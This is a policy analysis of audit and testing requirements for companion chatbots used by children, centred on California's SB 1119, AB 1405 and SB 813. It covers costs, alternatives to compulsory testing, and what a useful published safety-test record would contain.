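New York also shows that lawmakers have to settle details that can seem merely technical. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* explains, the city's rules left auditors to work out how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer could exclude data from certain periods as long as it disclosed the choice. Under a similar rule, a chatbot company could leave out data from the month after a bad update.

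The Chamber's coalition's more fundamental objection is that no auditor could do this job. It argues that audits need clear standards, and that researchers who have spent their careers studying technology's effects on young people still haven't reached clear conclusions. The March 2026 draft of SB 1119, which the letter addresses, covered severe psychological harm to a "reasonable child". The coalition asks how an auditing firm could decide what that hypothetical child would feel when children's resilience and circumstances vary so much.

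This objection is persuasive for the vaguest kinds of harm. Jafari and colleagues found that three psychiatrists who rated the same chatbot replies barely agreed with one another, so accountants are unlikely to do better. But an auditor can check, without a theory of child development, whether an alert reached a parent, whether the chatbot gave the right hotline number, or whether teen settings switched on for an account registered to a 14-year-old. The fourth premise is therefore plausible for specific, observable claims and doubtful for broad ones such as "this chatbot is good for teenagers' mental health". A law limited to specific claims would leave emotional dependence, perhaps the most common harm, largely to researchers.

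### What the tests would cost

The Chamber's coalition says that companies subject to the DSA have spent millions of dollars on outside fees and countless hours of staff time, but it doesn't break down the costs. It also says that qualified auditors are scarce and that a new audit has to begin as soon as the last one ends. Brundage and colleagues' rough estimates for auditing frontier AI companies start at $300,000, which suggests that the coalition's figure is realistic for a thorough audit of a large company.

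The financial burden of testing depends mainly on the number of users. A $5 million annual audit of ChatGPT would cost about three cents for each of its 159.1 million search users in the EU. A $300,000 audit of a companion app with 50,000 users would cost $6 per user, which could be more than the app earns.

The benefit also grows with the number of users. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. The same rate would mean about 75 people at the small app and 75,000 at an app with 50 million users. US agencies often value a prevented death at $10 million or more when they assess safety rules. At that value, a $300,000 audit would justify its cost if it had a 3% chance of preventing one death. The audit seems worthwhile for the large app but not for the small one, though both judgments are guesses because nobody has measured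 how many deaths an audit prevents.

Exempting small companies, as the DSA does by applying its audits only above 45 million users, could send teenagers to small chatbots, some of which are among the least careful. Giving these companies a cheaper test would be better than not testing them. A regulator could buy ordinary accounts and run the same few hundred conversations on every app, large or small, at a fraction of the cost of a full audit. These tests would reveal nothing about a company's internal procedures, but they would identify an app that gives 13-year-olds suicide plans.

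Compulsory testing can also discourage useful products. *Null Compliance* reports that one employer said it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City, to comply with the law. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes similar caution among other employers. The Chamber's coalition fears that companies will withdraw tools designed to help children learn. Losing a good tutoring tool would matter more than losing a companion app that can't pass a basic safety test.

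### Conflicting rules, trade secrets and free speech

Ambrose counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbots and warns of a patchwork of rules that would complicate compliance and fail to protect children. The Chamber's coalition said that SB 1119 overlaps with SB 243, a 2025 California chatbot law, and urged lawmakers to learn from that law first. The concern about a patchwork is a good argument against 50 different tests, but not against one test that many states accept or the single federal requirement that Maloney wants from Congress. States could also agree on a set of test conversations and a report format while keeping their own penalties.

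Companies also worry about what auditors might reveal. The March draft would have let California's attorney general share audits with qualified researchers, and the coalition objected that these could include advocacy organisations. Some secrecy is justified, since a competitor might learn from a description of how a model works, but a failure rate for crisis referrals reveals little of commercial value. Platforms already publish non-confidential versions of their DSA audits, so trade secrets can be separated from results like these, although companies will often be tempted to claim that embarrassing results are trade secrets.

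The US Constitution may set a firmer limit. The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. In August 2024, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court upheld a block on part of a California law that required online businesses to report on how their services might expose children to harmful material. The judges thought the requirement was probably unconstitutional because it forced companies to give opinions on a contested subject and to act on them.

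A chatbot law would be most vulnerable in court if it required operators to give written opinions on which conversations are psychologically harmful. Requiring facts, such as how many test messages triggered an alert, would be safer because courts have usually given governments more room to require factual disclosures about products. An outside tester's report is safer still in one respect, because the operator doesn't have to express the opinions. But courts could still object if the law then penalised a company for what its chatbot had lawfully said.

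### False reassurance

A compulsory test can make people trust a product more than they should. Gerchick and colleagues recall that when New York's law took effect, some news outlets said it made companies prove that their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist". The audits measured only selection or scoring rates by sex and race, and an employer whose rates showed large disparities could comply by publishing them. A parent who reads that a chatbot is "independently audited" might similarly assume that someone has tested how it talks to children, although under SB 1119 the auditor might have examined only policies and records.

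This risk is real, but people already get reassurance from companies' own claims, many of which no outsider can check. An audit makes matters worse only if people trust it more than it deserves. Lawmakers can reduce that danger by requiring each report to begin with what the tester did, which version she tested and what she didn't examine. They could also forbid operators from advertising an audit as proof of safety.

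### Alternatives to compulsory testing

Someone can accept that chatbots need outside scrutiny and still prefer a remedy other than compulsory independent testing. The table shows which of the five premises each alternative relies on or accepts. It includes ITIF's programme because that is the main proposal from sceptics.

| Alternative | Users can't judge | Companies under-test or under-report | Access can be refused | Independent tests are reliable | Compulsory tests are worth the cost |
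|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Yes | Yes | Yes, but courts can order disclosure | Not needed | No |
| Duty of care (Americans for Responsible Innovation) | Yes | Yes | Largely | Partly; the company may run the tests | Yes, for safety evaluations |
| Government testing | Yes | Yes | Yes, if companies have to cooperate | Yes | Yes, if the state runs them |
| Voluntary certification | Yes | Partly | Not a serious problem | Yes | No |
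| Parental controls and self-regulation (Ambrose) | Only in part | Only in part | Not addressed | Not addressed | Doubtful, given the cost of many state rules |

**Liability** lets injured people sue. It leaves companies free to choose their own precautions and costs little when nothing goes wrong. A court can order a company to hand over records that no voluntary tester would see. But liability works only after someone has been hurt, and only if the chatbot can be shown to have contributed. The evidence may remain sealed, as most of Adam Raine's chats did for months, and a settlement can keep it private permanently.

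The company may also be unable to pay. Character.AI, which faced claims over several teenagers' suicides, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. According to Maloney, Disney has opened the bidding for a licence to its technology at $20 million and is hiring much of its staff. The families may have to compete with other creditors for whatever is left, while another company uses the technology. The threat of lawsuits does little to deter a start-up with few assets to lose.

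A **duty of care** would require companies to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to minors. Maloney wants Congress to impose one on chatbot companies and to make them demonstrate reasonable care through safety evaluations with published results. A duty of care suits a fast-changing product because lawmakers don't have to list every precaution in advance. That flexibility also makes it hard to enforce, because a court or regulator has to decide what was reasonable.

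Maloney suggests that under such a law OpenAI would probably have caught the missing crisis referrals that Common Sense Media found in ChatGPT for Teens. This is less certain than Maloney implies, because OpenAI already tests its models on suicide and self-harm, and it answered the criticism with its own figures. A duty to evaluate wouldn't settle such a dispute unless the law also set the standard or let an outsider grade the chatbot's replies. A duty of care and independent testing therefore work better together, because the duty gives a company a reason to fix what the tester finds.

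Under government testing, operators no longer choose and pay their own examiners. If companies must cooperate, it is a form of compulsory independent testing, and a public institute could run the same set of conversations on every product and publish comparable results. The institute would face the same hiring and political problems as existing ones. In the United States, officials who grade a chatbot's replies on politically sensitive subjects might also be tempted to favour their own views. Limiting the tests to matters such as crisis referrals and age settings would reduce that temptation.

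**Voluntary certification** lets a company invite an approved tester and advertise a good result. California's 2026 laws include a voluntary verification scheme. Certification avoids most of the legal objections, costs nothing for companies that don't want it, and lets testers develop their methods before anyone has to rely on them. If schools or app stores accepted only certified chatbots, companies would have a strong reason to apply.

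The weakness of voluntary testing is that companies that expect a bad result can stay away, as New York's audits showed. If ten companion apps were on the market and only the four that would pass applied, every published result would be favourable. A parent whose child used one of the other six would find no certificate, and couldn't tell whether the app had failed a private test or had never taken one.

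## What California's 2026 laws require

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, passed in 2025 without the outside audit requirement that early drafts had included. One of three laws signed in September 2026 restores that requirement, but only for the largest operators and only from 2029. As written, that law would let an auditor complete the audit without sending the chatbot a message.

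### SB 243 and the ballot measure

SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 13 October 2025, requires chatbot operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must also keep a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, publish its details, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Users known to be minors must get a reminder every three hours that the chatbot isn't human, as Fortune (2025) reported.

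From July 2027, operators must report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post data from the reports on its website. The reports will include the number of crisis referrals each operator issued. Like OpenAI's hotline figures, that number doesn't show how many times the operator failed to give a referral when one was needed.

SB 243 doesn't require anyone outside the company to check these figures. Early versions of the bill required a third-party audit, but lawmakers removed it after companies objected to the cost and the risk of exposing proprietary information, according to a letter from the industry group TechNet quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). Common Sense Media and other child safety groups eventually opposed the bill because of its "industry-friendly exemptions", according to SiliconANGLE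 (2025).

Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that Common Sense Media had sponsored because he feared it might amount to a ban on chatbots for minors, and he promised to work on another in 2026. Common Sense Media and OpenAI then prepared competing ballot initiatives, which let California's voters pass a law directly. On 9 January 2026 Common Sense Media (2026) announced that the two had merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which included independent audits. Jim Steyer, Common Sense Media's chief executive, called the compromise "the strongest youth AI safety measure in the nation's history" (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Child Safety Group Back Compromise California Measure* (2026)).

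Other child safety groups disagreed. A coalition published an open letter against OpenAI writing its own regulations, and the advocacy group Children Now complained of "numerous loopholes" and weak enforcement. Common Sense Media and OpenAI put the measure on hold, and lawmakers used its framework for SB 1119. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it, but they too preferred that the Legislature settle the matter.

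### Who Adam's Law covers

SB 1119 passed the Senate by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, whose parents called it "a serious and much needed step forward".

The law applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to users in California. It exempts universities that offer one only for education and organisations that offer one only to their staff. The definition of a companion chatbot comes from SB 243 and excludes customer service bots and video game characters. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection believes the definition can include general assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, because many of them use emotional language and remember earlier chats.

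Every operator must either determine its users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. The main evidence of age will be a signal that phones and computers start sending to apps in 2027, based on what a parent entered when setting up the device.

Most of the other duties apply only to operators that allow minors. If Claude counts as a companion chatbot, Anthropic will have to check ages and publish a description of how it does so. Anthropic bars minors, so it won't need a risk assessment or an audit. The law therefore exempts adults-only chatbots from the audit without requiring an outsider to check that they keep minors out.

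### What operators must do and publish

The risk assessment that operators must complete before a launch or substantial modification, from 1 July 2027, covers four kinds of harm:

- physical or financial harm
- severe psychological or emotional harm to a "reasonable child"
- highly offensive intrusions on privacy
- illegal discrimination.

The operator must summarise "any evaluation" of each harm, but the law doesn't set a minimum number of test conversations or a pass mark. An operator can use one assessment for several comparable chatbots, or reuse one written for another law if the scope and effect are similar.

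The public gets a different document, the child safety policy, which must give a "high-level description" of how the chatbot is designed to prevent harm, how the operator identifies children, and how it handles crises and advertising. An operator could explain in its policy that a classifier detects signs of self-harm and triggers a referral, but leave out how often the classifier misses them.

SB 1119 also makes several voluntary measures mandatory. By default, a child can chat for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and gets no push notifications. Memory is also off by default, although the law appears to let operators turn it on for 16- and 17-year-olds if they add guardrails. If an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must alert a linked parent or give the child a quick way to reach a crisis line. It must also take reasonable measures to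 stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be human or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.

One required test involves real users. By January 2028, and every two years after that, operators must test whether representative groups of children and parents can find and use the safety features. This could show that parents overlook the alert setting, but it would not show whether the alerts work.

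SB 1119 may also leave a gap between the old rules for minors and the new ones. It deletes SB 243's rules for minors, including the three-hour reminder. California laws normally take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them, and the text reproduced by CalMatters gives no later date for the deletion. The old rules would then end on 1 January 2027, six months before the new ones begin.

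### Penalties

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. If a negligent violation affected 2,000 children, the maximum would be $10 million. The maximum for a missing audit is harder to calculate because the law doesn't define which children an unaudited chatbot "affects".

Families can sue only if a child suffers actual harm from a breach of certain duties, such as those on crisis response, default settings and harmful replies. They can recover actual damages and legal fees. They can't sue an operator for skipping its audit or writing a poor risk assessment, so only prosecutors can enforce those duties.

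### Whether the auditor must test the chatbot

SB 1119 defines a child safety audit as an assessment of the "internal controls, processes, and systems" that the operator needs in order to comply with the law. The auditor must report whether the operator "established and adhered to policies and practices", describe the operator's protections, and document "the testing that was performed" to find out whether they work. The operator can do all of that testing itself.

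The auditor's right of access is also limited to documents. She can demand "all documentation reasonably necessary" for the audit, but the law doesn't mention test accounts, the model or real conversations. The operator can restrict her note-taking and make her read sensitive material on its premises.

There is a reasonable argument that the auditor should test the chatbot's behaviour anyway. If an operator's policy is to refer every suicidal child to a crisis line, sending the chatbot some messages is an obvious way to check that it follows the policy. The law doesn't forbid this, but an auditor could probably meet every requirement by reading the policy, the operator's test results and the minutes of the meeting that approved them.

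That could change without a new law. AB 1405, the companion law on auditors, requires them to follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. If such a standard for auditing chatbots included test conversations, auditors would have to run them. The state agency in charge of AB 1405 can also write regulations, but it isn't clear that it could require behaviour tests, because both laws define the audit by its focus on controls.

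### Two versions of the audit rules

The enacted law contains two versions of section 21814, which covers audits. The shorter version applies if AB 1405 becomes law and takes effect by 1 January 2027; otherwise, the longer one applies. Newsom signed AB 1405, which became law on 9 September 2026 and, under the usual rule, takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the shorter version will apply. AB 1405 can take effect then even though its duty to register doesn't begin until 2029.

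The shorter version leaves out every detailed rule on the auditor's independence and competence. It also omits four items from the audit report: the people involved, their conflicts of interest, the audit's methods, and the lead auditor's certification of the results under penalty of perjury. The official summary of SB 1119 still mentions that certification, but auditors won't have to make it.

AB 1405 supplies substitutes for most of the missing rules, as the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows:

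| Subject | Longer version, not in force | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial ties | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | No interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair independence |
| Fee | Can't depend on the results | Must be reasonable; no explicit ban on linking it to the results |
| Previous work | No specific rule | Auditors can't assess their own work, and staff can't audit work they had a material role in at the operator within the past year |
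| Limits of the audit | Methods and information reviewed | Anything in scope that the auditor didn't assess, and material gaps in evidence or access |
| Signature | Under penalty of perjury | Signed statement that the audit followed AB 1405 |

AB 1405 is stricter in some respects. Particularly useful is its requirement that auditors report being refused important records. A fee that depended on a good result would probably count as an interest that impairs independence, even without an explicit ban. But the operator still chooses and pays the auditor, and neither law limits how much of an auditor's income can come from one client.

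Lawmakers also weakened AB 1405's rule on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit. Earlier drafts would have barred an auditor from doing so for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars the people conducting an audit from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit.

### Registered auditors and accountants

AB 1405 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may audit internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. To register, an auditor pays a fee and files details of its services, its certifications and the standards it uses. The law doesn't require an exam, and the registry must carry a notice that registration isn't a state endorsement.

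Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules. Auditing firms can't punish employees who report violations. These are improvements on New York's hiring audits, where no public body kept track of the auditors.

Licensed accountants must register too, but AB 1405 treats them as meeting its rules on independence and report contents if they follow their own profession's standards and cover the required subjects. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, the California Board of Accountancy investigates. The state's accountancy society had argued that this kind of work is already part of its members' practice and covered by existing rules.

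Unlike many new AI auditing firms, accountants have established ethics rules and licences they can lose. But they are trained to check controls, not to judge how a chatbot should answer a suicidal teenager. An accounting firm, PwC, wrote Facebook's favourable privacy assessment.

Another weakness is that AB 1405's rules on independence, which apply to registered auditors, may not cover the first round of audits. The operator of an existing chatbot must have its first audit done by 1 January 2029, so most of the work will take place in 2028. The agency starts issuing registration numbers only on the day of that deadline. An auditor who finishes in December 2028 may therefore be bound only by SB 1119's requirement that she be an "independent third-party auditor", plus her professional rules if she is an accountant. Lawmakers could fix this by opening the registry a year earlier.

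Until 2032, the audit rules exempt any operator whose gross revenue was below $500 million in the previous calendar year. Gross revenue here means all of the company's revenue, not just revenue from its chatbot. A large retailer with a little-used companion chatbot for teenagers would therefore need an audit. A companion app with millions of young users and $100 million in revenue would be exempt from the audit, though it would still have to assess its risks and follow the other safety rules.

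### Who sees the results

The auditor gives her full report to the operator. Everyone else depends on the operator to pass something on.

| Reader | What they receive | Deadline for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | A summary by the operator | 30 business days after it gets the report |
| Attorney General, on request for cause | The full report, with redactions for trade secrets and privacy | 30 business days after the request |
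| Parents, researchers and journalists | A "high-level summary" on the operator's website | 90 days after it gets the report |

A responsible officer must attest that the summary for the Attorney General is accurate, but not under penalty of perjury. The summary must describe the auditor's findings on policies, protections, departures from the law and internal controls. It doesn't have to cover the section on the audit's limits that AB 1405 requires. If an auditor wrote there that she had no access to the logs of parental alerts, the operator could leave this out of both summaries.

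The Attorney General needs cause to ask for the full report, but the law doesn't define what counts as cause. A carefully worded summary is unlikely to provide it, so it will more often come from a lawsuit, a news story, an outside test like Common Sense Media's, or the public complaint system that the Attorney General must set up by 2028. The Attorney General must keep the report confidential but can use it to enforce the law.

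### How the audit changed between drafts

The spring 2026 drafts would have given the state a much larger role. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* describes annual independent audits and reporting by the Attorney General. Under the draft covered in the California Legislature's *SB 1119 (Padilla)*, the Attorney General would also have set the standards for auditors and created a process for researchers to request data. Lawmakers rewrote these provisions in the summer and again in late August, days before the final vote.

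| | Spring and June drafts | Summer draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Every year | Every two years | Every two years |
| First audit of existing chatbots | 180 days after the Attorney General's regulations | By July 2027 | By January 2029 |
| Small operators | Included | Included | Exempt until 2032 |
| What the auditor judges | Compliance with the law | Whether the operator "substantially complied" | Whether it set up and followed policies for complying |
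| Source of auditor standards | Attorney General | The bill itself | AB 1405 |
| What the Attorney General gets | Full report | Full report | Operator's summary, or the full report for cause |
| What the public gets | Yearly state report summarising every audit | Full report with redactions | Operator's summary |
| What researchers get | Some audit data | Some audit data | Nothing beyond the public summary |

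The most important change for outsiders came in late August. The summer draft would have let the public read the auditor's report, with redactions, but they can now read only what the operator chooses to put in a summary. The spring drafts wouldn't have published full reports either, but the Attorney General would have written the public account, including common failings across the industry and data on how many operators complied.

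The change in what the auditor judges also gave auditors less reason to look at a chatbot's replies. To decide whether an operator had "substantially complied" with a duty to prevent harmful replies, an auditor would have had good reason to look at some replies. Deciding whether the operator followed its policies mostly requires checking records. Lawmakers made a similar change to SB 813, the third law, which at one stage defined an audit as a check on whether an AI system met minimum safety requirements. This suggests they chose the narrower definition deliberately.

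Some of the changes are easier to defend, such as requiring audits every two years, which Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group that wanted a stronger bill overall, had recommended. Dropping the public report is harder to justify, because lawmakers could have protected trade secrets with the redactions in the summer draft and still let the auditor write the public summary.

### One operator, from tests to published summary

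Suppose Fernway, an invented company with $600 million in revenue in 2028, plans to launch Juniper, a study companion open to teenagers, on 1 June 2029. Because the launch falls after the January deadline, Fernway needs an audit before releasing Juniper.

1. **January.** Fernway runs 1,000 test conversations in which a simulated teenager shows signs of suicidal intent. Juniper fails to offer a crisis referral in 60 of them. Fernway adjusts a filter and repeats the test, and the number falls to 20. It records both results in its risk assessment.
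2. **February to April.** Fernway hires a registered accounting firm. The auditors read the crisis protocol, confirm who approved the filter change and examine both sets of results. They don't talk to Juniper. They also find that the two-hour daily limit resets when a teenager switches from a phone to a laptop.
3. **1 May.** The auditors deliver their report, and Fernway fixes the time limit.
4. **1 June.** Fernway launches Juniper and publishes its child safety policy.
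5. **13 June.** The Attorney General's summary is due. It describes the protections, Fernway's testing and the problem with the time limit.
6. **30 July.** The public summary is due, two months after children began using Juniper. Fernway writes that independent auditors examined its policies for every legal requirement and that it has corrected the one departure they found.

The public summary is true, but a parent who reads it won't learn that Juniper missed one referral in 50 in its last test, or that the auditors relied on Fernway's own conversations. Fernway could publish both facts, but the "high-level summary" requirement probably doesn't oblige it to.

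The first audit also takes place before launch, when there are no real parental alerts to sample, so the auditors can confirm that Fernway has a procedure for handling them but not that its staff follow it. Unless Fernway plans a riskier version, the next audit isn't due until 2031. A short follow-up audit six months after launch would provide more information about the alerts than the first.

### SB 813's voluntary verification

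SB 813 lets the Government Operations Agency designate some AI auditors as independent verification organisations, or IVOs. By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish the criteria and explain how it can suspend an IVO. The criteria must cover technical expertise, conflicts of interest and the ability to assess the risks of an AI system in operation. Applicants must describe the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the framework as voluntary and flexible in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

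An IVO could be a better source of behaviour tests than a child safety auditor, because it must show that it can choose suitable ways to measure risk. It can charge market rates, but its fee can't depend on the result. Each year it must send the agency and the Legislature a summary of its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. The law doesn't require it to publish its findings about a particular chatbot.

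Companies do not have to hire an IVO, and the final law gives them only a modest reason to. An early draft would have given developers a defence against injury claims if an approved organisation had certified their product. A later draft replaced this with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut. Under the final text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an audit that meets a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

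Dropping the legal protection was sensible, because a certificate issued in March would have helped an operator defend a different version of its chatbot in November. But without that protection, companies may not pay for verification until schools, insurers or app stores ask for it.

### OpenAI's support and the remaining objections

OpenAI endorsed SB 1119 before the final vote. In *OpenAI supports California’s bill to advance youth AI safety*, O’Leary (2026), the company's vice president for global policy, listed independent audits among the key requirements it strongly supported. In a letter to Newsom, *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), OpenAI also praised lawmakers for preserving "responsible uses of memory". In September the company also backed bills on AI safety assessments and standards for auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of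 California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

The letter is dated 28 August, the day lawmakers made the last amendments. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* relays a Politico report that OpenAI's chief executive tried to speak with the governor that week, and that the amendments narrowed families' right to sue. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two men spoke directly, and Gizmodo said Altman's role was unclear. OpenAI's endorsement is therefore good evidence that it can accept the final audit rules, but not that it would have accepted the stricter ones.

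Most of the published objections were to earlier drafts, but several apply equally to the final text. It keeps the "reasonable child" standard that the Chamber's coalition criticised. TechNet objected to fixed time limits because the law also covers general assistants. A 17-year-old who uses ChatGPT for schoolwork could reach the two-hour limit while writing a long essay, and nobody can raise the limit if she has no linked parent account. This criticism seems fair, and lawmakers could address it by not counting time spent in a study mode.

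Lawmakers only partly addressed other complaints. Start-ups had objected to the cost of audits and risk assessments, and the final law postpones the audits but not the risk assessments. Companies had also criticised overlapping rules. Deleting SB 243's rules for minors removed some of the overlap, but operators still have to follow two laws on crisis referrals.

Some of the bill's supporters wanted stricter limits on what chatbots may say to children, and a teachers' union asked for a ban on simulating affection or friendship. The summer draft required reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from "expressing an emotional attachment to the child", but lawmakers deleted that line in August. The final law still covers romantic interest and claims of a special relationship. A chatbot that tells a lonely 13-year-old "I missed you today" might break the separate rule against claiming to feel emotion.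 However, an auditor who reads only policies and records would probably not see the message.

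## What companies would have to disclose about their safety tests

California's laws don't require operators to tell parents or researchers how often a safety measure fails, either in SB 1119's audit summaries or in SB 243's annual reports. A law that required this would have to specify what a published result must contain, who can see it and how soon.

### A usable test record

The table is a test record for Juniper, the fictional study companion that Fernway tested in January 2029. The last column lists what a reader couldn't judge if Fernway left that entry out.

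| Item | Juniper's entry | What its absence would hide |
|---|---|---|
| Version and date | Build 1.0.3, tested 22–26 January 2029 | Whether the result applies to the chatbot now in use |
| Standard | Offers the 988 line within two replies of a clear sign of suicidal intent | What Fernway counts as a failure |
| Choice of prompts | 1,000 scenarios, picked at random from 5,000 by clinicians, each run once | Whether Fernway chose easy cases |
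| Conversation length | Up to 20 user messages | Whether the result covers long conversations |
| Account type | New US accounts, age 15, teen settings on, memory off | Whether the result applies to a particular child |
| Tests and failures | 20 failures in 1,000 conversations: 2%, with a 95% interval of 1.3–3.1% | How precise the figure is |
| Graders | An automated grader; clinicians rechecked a random 200 verdicts and agreed with all of them | Whether the grader missed failures |
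| Known gaps | English only; no accounts with months of history | Which users the test left out |
| Earlier runs | 60 failures on the same scenarios, before a filter change | Whether 2% was the best of several results |
| Fixes and changes since | Time-limit bug fixed in May; model and filters unchanged | Whether anyone needs to test again |

A pass rate is hard to interpret without the number of tests. Suppose Fernway published only one sentence: "Juniper offered the crisis line in 98% of test conversations." If it had run 50 conversations and seen one failure, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 10%. A parent might prefer Juniper to a rival that scored 96%, not knowing that the difference was one conversation.

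Leaving out the version is just as damaging. Fernway got 94% and 98% from two versions of Juniper in the same month, and by September Fernway might have replaced the model. The sentence would still be true of the late-January build, but a reader could not tell that her child was using a different build.

Even a complete record needs careful reading. If clinicians agree with all 200 verdicts they recheck, the grader's error rate could still be about 1.5%, by the rule of three. That could mean 15 missed failures in 1,000 conversations, on top of the 20 that the grader found. The interval of 1.3–3.1% doesn't account for these possible misses. Fernway also reused its scenarios after seeing which ones Juniper had failed, so the filter change may work better on those scenarios than on similar ones. Readers can spot this reuse in the entry on earlier runs and ask for a test on new scenarios.

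The record fits on one page, and Fernway would already have nearly all of this information if it had run the test properly.

### A checklist from another field

The most developed checklist of this kind covers tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria for reporting such tests, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A company's report gets one point, half a point or nothing for each criterion. For example, a report meets the minimum for one criterion if it states how many questions the model answered. If the company used only part of a longer test, it earns full credit by also giving the original length and explaining how it chose the questions.

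Much of STREAM carries over to chatbots with little change. It asks for the exact version, the safety measures that were active, the uncertainty of the result, and how often human graders agreed with one another. It also asks for several things that Juniper's record lacks:

- a sample question and answer, with a note on whether they are typical
- the result that would have changed the company's conclusion, and whether the company fixed it in advance
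- how long staff had to interpret the results before release
- any notable disagreement about what the results meant.

The last item would have been useful in April 2025, when some of OpenAI's testers thought the new GPT-4o seemed slightly off. The second item would have made Fernway commit to a threshold beforehand. If it had announced that it would not launch Juniper with a failure rate above 3%, readers would know that the first run failed and the second passed. They would learn much less from a threshold that Fernway chose afterwards.

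One STREAM item needs adapting, because the best disclosure would include results both with and without safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues worry that results published only with safeguards on make a model look less dangerous than it will be once someone gets round the safeguards. But parents need the result with safeguards on, because that is the product their children use. If Juniper failed in 2% of conversations with its filter and 15% without it, readers would know how much its safety depended on the filter.

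STREAM measures only how well a company reports its tests. As McCaslin and colleagues stress, a report can score full marks while describing badly designed tests, so nobody should use the score to decide whether a model is safe. A full report does let an expert see that the tests were bad. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the checklist to three companies' reports from spring 2025, partly to learn which items companies would find difficult. A chatbot version could build on STREAM.

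### What companies disclose now

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on 100 kinds of information they could make public, from training data to the effects of their models on society. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM got 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney got 14 each.

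The fall was this large partly because the researchers changed many of the indicators and assessed some companies for the first time. But they also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to publish. Of the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores in 2023 and the lowest in 2025.

Companies disclosed more about test results than about many other subjects. They tended to publish evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. Usage data, which outsiders would need to estimate failure rates among real users, was among the least disclosed subjects.

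The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. Corporate customers can refuse to buy until they have seen the documentation, which parents mostly can't do. This is only one possible explanation for the high scores, but it fits Wan and colleagues' view that scores mainly reflect how highly a company prioritizes transparency. IBM's score of 95 suggests that secrecy is largely a choice, although IBM doesn't have hundreds of millions of consumers trying to get around its filters.

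The index covers models and the companies that develop them, not chatbot products, so a company could score well without publishing anything about its parental alerts.

### Test results that emerged in court

Companies may also have test results that outsiders don't know about. New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta in 2023, mainly over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram, and the trial began in February 2026. Damon McCoy, a New York University (NYU) computer scientist and expert witness in the case, cited internal tests in which Meta's AI chatbots violated the company's content policies up to 67% of the time, according to NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*.

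Readers of that notice would assume that the figure describes chatbots children were using. The Axios news story is now headlined *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026). The 67% is therefore evidence that Meta found serious failures in a product before releasing it, which is the purpose of such tests, and not that Meta AI failed children two-thirds of the time. NYU's notice also omits the number of conversations, so the figure could represent two failures in three or 670 in 1,000. "Up to" implies that it is the worst of several results.

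McCoy also told the court that internal documents showed Meta had launched its chatbot features without proper testing, as Hughes (2026) reported in *Meta 'shipped' products without proper testing, expert says in New Mexico trial*. To assess both claims, an outsider would need a list of Meta's chatbot versions and the tests each one had before launch, which Meta hasn't had to publish.

Even the state of New Mexico had trouble getting Meta's records. According to a summary of Business Insider's *Meta balked at turning over AI chatbot records in lawsuit*, it filed motions alleging that Meta had refused to hand over all its internal documents on chatbots that reportedly had sexualised conversations with minors. Meta's lawyers argued that the material was irrelevant and fell outside an earlier court order. Other states can use the same process, but parents and researchers can't.

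Meta regularly publishes Community Standards Enforcement Reports, which estimate how common rule-breaking content is on its social networks. In its *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the New Mexico First Judicial District Court found these reports insufficient to inform the public about the risks to young users. One expert had testified that they measure the problems Meta can detect, not how common the problems really are. A chatbot operator would make the same mistake if it published only the failures its own filter had caught.

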